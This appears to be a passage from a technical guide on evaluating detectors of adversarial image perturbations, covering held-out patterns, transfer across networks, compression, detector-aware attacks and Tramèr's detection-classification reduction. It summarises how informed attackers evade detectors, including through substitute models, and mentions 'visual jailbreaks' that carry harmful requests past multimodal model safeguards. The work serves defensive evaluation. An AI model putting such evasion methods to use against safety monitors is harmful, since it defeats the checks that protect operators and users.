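Most tests hold out images, but for universal perturbations the patterns must also be new to the detector. Ten thousand test images with the same pattern give a precise detection rate for that pattern but almost no information about others, so the number of patterns matters most. If a detector reliably catches all of 20 new patterns, up to 14% of such patterns could still escape it at the 95% confidence level. The 20 patterns should come from separate training runs, with different training images and different attacked classes.

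The test also needs to include networks the detector was not trained on, because operators replace their models. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) took detectors that read one network's inner layers and attached them to another network without retraining. The AUC, averaged over three image collections, three pairs of networks and four attacks, was 0.30, so the detectors tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than perturbed ones. Detectors trained from scratch on the new network reached 0.84. A method that kept part of the old detector and adapted the rest reached 0.88, but did worse than retraining when only 1% of the data for the new network was available.

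The attacks in that experiment targeted each detector as well as the network, which may explain why the AUC fell below 0.5 instead of stopping near it. The lowest figure, 0.14, comes from a pair whose layers differ in size, so the connection between the old detector and the new network was random. The AUC was still only 0.31 to 0.44 between two closely related networks, so an operator should repeat the whole test every time the model changes.

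A detector that doesn't use the network avoids this problem but can still fail on an unfamiliar attack. FeatureLens reduces each image to 51 numbers: 9 for frequency content, 39 for brightness gradients, 2 for edges and texture, and 1 for distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier then labels the image as clean or perturbed. Its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they tested it on attacks it had not been trained on.

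The 86.17% comes from a version trained on the CW attack and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its AUC on the same test was 99.19%. The scores still separated perturbed from clean images almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place, so the false-alarm and miss rates added up to about 28%. An operator doesn't have the new attack in advance and can't adjust the threshold for it, so the 86.17% is the better guide to performance in use.

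Yang and colleagues also tried FeatureLens on "visual jailbreaks", perturbed images that help a harmful request get past the safeguards of a model that handles both images and text. Its accuracy was 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16 and 98.2% with no size limit. Each figure comes from about 200 test images, so the lower one has a standard error of more than two percentage points.

It is less clear how well MSIS detects new attacks. Yue and colleagues report that it learned different weights for different attacks, which suggests that they trained and tested it on the same attack each time. If so, its high AUC is weak evidence that it would detect other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks side by side, so readers can easily see how much performance drops on unfamiliar ones.

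### Separate changed predictions from unchanged ones

Researchers often keep only the perturbed images that fool the network. Yue and colleagues did so, which removed about 42% of the images for the FGSM attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The rule makes sense for attacks on single images, since a failed attack does no harm, but it would discard most of the images that carry a single-class universal perturbation.

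A detector's measured detection rate can depend heavily on which perturbed images are counted. For example, a hypothetical detector might flag 90% of perturbed images whose predicted label changed, but only 10% of those whose label stayed the same.

| Perturbation | Labels changed | Perturbed images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All-class | 90% | 82% |
| Single-class with heavy spillover | 16% | 23% |
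| Perfectly selective, one class in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A test that kept only successful attacks would give a detection rate of 90% in every row. The overall rate is just as incomplete, because it doesn't show that the detector catches harmful images equally well in all three rows. An evaluator therefore has to publish both rates, along with the share of labels that changed.

If the detector misses an image whose label changed, the attack has succeeded. Missing an image whose label stayed the same does no immediate harm, but the operator loses a chance to discover that the source is compromised.

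The breakdown by class should cover both the true class and the predicted class. If a detector has a separate threshold for each predicted class, as in *Learning to Verify*, it compares a misclassified image with the threshold for the sink class. An attacker can choose that class and will prefer the one where the detector is weakest. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test contains 100 successful attacks for each of ten target classes, but their main results average over all ten. The detection rate for the weakest class would be more useful to a defender. That rate would need to be confirmed on new images, because a rate of 40% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the lowest of ten such rates is likely to be low partly by chance.

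### Put the images through ordinary processing

Real images have usually been through compression, resizing or a change of brightness before they reach a classifier. These steps can erase the signal that a detector relies on. In the case of MSIS, that signal is the average change in the network's class probabilities $p(x)$ when random noise $\eta$ of strength $\sigma$ is added:

$$S(x,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - p(x+\eta)\|_1, \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

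MSIS estimates $S$ at four noise strengths, with ten random samples at each. It then repeats the measurement after dividing the logits by 5, which evens out the probabilities and reveals changes that the network's overconfidence would otherwise mask. The ninth number is the difference between the two versions of the output, and a simple classifier combines all nine into a score.

Yue and colleagues applied the same four kinds of processing to clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Each cell below gives the AUC, followed by the false-alarm rate at which the detector catches 95% of the perturbed images.

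| Processing | PGD attack | CW attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% / 4.4% | 89.0% / 38.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 53.0% / 91.4% | 51.1% / 94.2% |
| Reduction to 4 bits per value | 98.5% / 6.6% | 82.0% / 47.2% |
| Faint random noise | 98.8% / 5.8% | 79.1% / 51.2% |
| Brightness reduced by a fifth | 98.9% / 3.2% | 87.3% / 37.2% |

JPEG compression left the detector barely better than chance, while the other steps did little damage under PGD. (The unprocessed AUC for CW is almost nine points below the one in the paper's main results, and Yue and colleagues don't explain the difference.) They don't report how many of the compressed images still fooled the network. Compression can remove a perturbation's effect along with the detector's signal, and missing an image that the network now classifies correctly is much less serious than missing one it still misclassifies. The operator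 should therefore record the network's predictions before and after processing.

Compression can also inflate a detector's test score. If the clean test images have been saved as JPEG files and the perturbed ones haven't, the detector may score well just by recognising compression. Both sets therefore need the same processing history. This matters for FeatureLens because its decisions depend most on frequency and gradient statistics, which compression also changes.

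### Attack the detector

None of the steps so far involves an attacker who knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against such attackers and defeated all ten. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows its design and training procedure but has no access to the trained detector.

Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, people could not tell the images that evaded the detectors from the originals. The least effective designs used a second neural network to spot attacks. Designs that worked directly on pixel values resisted only weak attacks, and only on MNIST,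 a collection of handwritten digits.

Those results concern perturbations fitted to single images. Goel constructed universal perturbations that evaded the thesis's own detector and still sent a high share of images into the sink class, even though one pattern had to work across many images. HyperNeuron is also weaker against informed attackers.

A detector can pass this step simply because the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on one detector left it catching 60% of the perturbed images, which would have made it look fairly robust, but a better-designed attack evaded it 98% of the time.

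The first test of MSIS, a recent detector, probably didn't find the worst case. Yue and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 against an attacker with full knowledge. The AUC fell from 96.75% to 80.54%, while 92.4% of the attacks still fooled the network. When the attacker put more weight on evasion, the AUC recovered to about 87% and only about half of the attacks succeeded. MSIS seems to hold up reasonably well in this test. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker had no access to the detector and worked from a substitute trained on half as much data. The AUC dropped from 91.08% to 16.00%, and every attack still fooled the network. The datasets differ, but an attacker with full knowledge could do anything that the second attacker did.

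There is no comparable figure for FeatureLens. Yang and colleagues tested it on familiar attacks, unfamiliar attacks and visual jailbreaks, but none of these was designed to evade it. An operator who expects attackers to study the detector therefore should not rely on its reported accuracy of up to 99.85%.

*Learning to Verify* reports a stricter test, in which attacks targeted each detector directly, with a budget of 8. Four standard detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of the perturbed images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, a "verifier", caught between 39% and 47% at the same rate, and between 22% and 29% at a 1% rate. The verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original labels of images perturbed to fool both networks. It raises an alarm when it assigns a low probability to the classifier's label.

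Nearly all of that advantage came from training on attacks designed to evade the verifier. Without that training, the AUC fell from 81.66% to 0.98%. The protection also depended on which norm limited the size of the perturbation. The verifier had been trained only on a maximum-norm attack. Against a Euclidean-norm attack, detection at a 5% false alarm rate fell to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on photographs of house numbers, but rose to 62% on STL-10. None of these attacks was universal, so the rates don't transfer directly to universal perturbations, but they give an idea of what a detector trained for this purpose could achieve in late 2026.

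### From a strong detector to a robust classifier

Some claims about detectors are implausible even before anyone attacks the detectors. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half as large. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses.

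Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, producing $\hat{x}$. Tramèr's classifier handles $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image.
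3. If no such image exists, it outputs a random label.

When the detector is robust on $x$, the classifier never needs the random label, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

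The detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct. The attacker and the search each use half of this distance, so a detector robust at a budget of 10 would yield a classifier robust at a budget of 5.

Nobody could run this classifier by checking every candidate. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, each with up to 11 options within a budget of 5, the number of candidates has more than 156,000 digits. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. A detector that implies a classifier more robust than any yet built therefore deserves as much doubt as a direct claim to have built one.

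To apply the argument, Tramèr subtracts a detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. The result is the minimum share of images on which the detector is robust. One CIFAR-10 detector had reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies robustness on at least 56% of images. The best known classifier was robust on only 10% at half the distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and applying the formula to those results assumes the attacks were the worst possible.

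The verifier in *Learning to Verify* passes this check. On CIFAR-10 it missed 57.2% of the attacks and flagged 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier got 6.6% of clean images wrong. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves about 31%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at half the budget. Passing the check means only that a result would not require a breakthrough, not that it is correct.

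The theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, because the classifier built from it could still be too slow to use. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a computationally inefficient detector robust at $\epsilon$, so a real advance on either problem would carry over to the other. Provable results are consistent with this. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4, and one detector on 37% at a budget of 8.

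More importantly for universal perturbations, the theorem is about detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget. It doesn't cover a detector designed only for fixed patterns or a monitor that looks for the same pattern across many images, because neither is meant to withstand every perturbation. It doesn't cover visible patches either, since the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Detectors for these narrower cases may be easier to build, but Goel's result shows that restricting the attacker to a universal pattern does not by itself make a detector safe.

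### Secrecy, randomness and cost

Keeping a detector secret prevents an attacker from tuning a pattern against that exact detector, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommended keeping their rectifier secret. But an attacker who knows the design can build a similar detector. Carlini and Wagner did this with separate training data, and 90% of the resulting digit images fooled the real system. Increasing the distortion by 15% raised that to 98%. MSIS also collapsed against an attacker who worked on a substitute. An operator who relies on secrecy should therefore test against an attacker who knows the design but not the trained detector.

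Randomness makes a detector harder to copy, because its response to the same image varies. Carlini and Wagner considered this the most promising direction. On CIFAR-10, the one detector of this kind they tested made the perturbation needed about five times larger, although people still couldn't see it. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes a detector that checks how an image responds to random noise. In the paper's own test, its detection rates fell when the attacker knew about the defence, but stayed high. Stronger attacks later broke it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as one of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 that all failed against attacks designed for them. For universal perturbations, Goel tried several random schemes and found that randomised smoothing, which combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an image, protected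 best against detector-aware patterns.

A detector can make attacks harder even if it can be evaded. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who knows the detector can bring its score close to that of a clean image, but only by accepting a lower success rate or a larger perturbation budget. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) makes a similar case for detectors that look for suspicious series of queries: the adaptive attack it tested succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. That kind of detector would be little use against an attacker who computes a universal pattern in advance on another network, since this takes no suspicious queries.

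Whether people can see the extra distortion depends on the images. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's study nearly doubled the average distortion an attack needed on handwritten digits, from 2.05 to 3.81, which people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, even the fivefold increase was invisible.

An attacker could have to give up more to evade a detector with a single-class perturbation than with one that affects all classes, because its training already has to balance lowering accuracy on the attacked class against leaving the other classes unaffected. No published test appears to have measured this. A test would fix the detector's threshold, let the attacker adapt, and report the accuracy drop on the attacked class, the spillover to other classes and the perturbation budget for the patterns that get through. If evasion doubled the spillover, for instance, the attack would become easier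 to notice from the model's errors.
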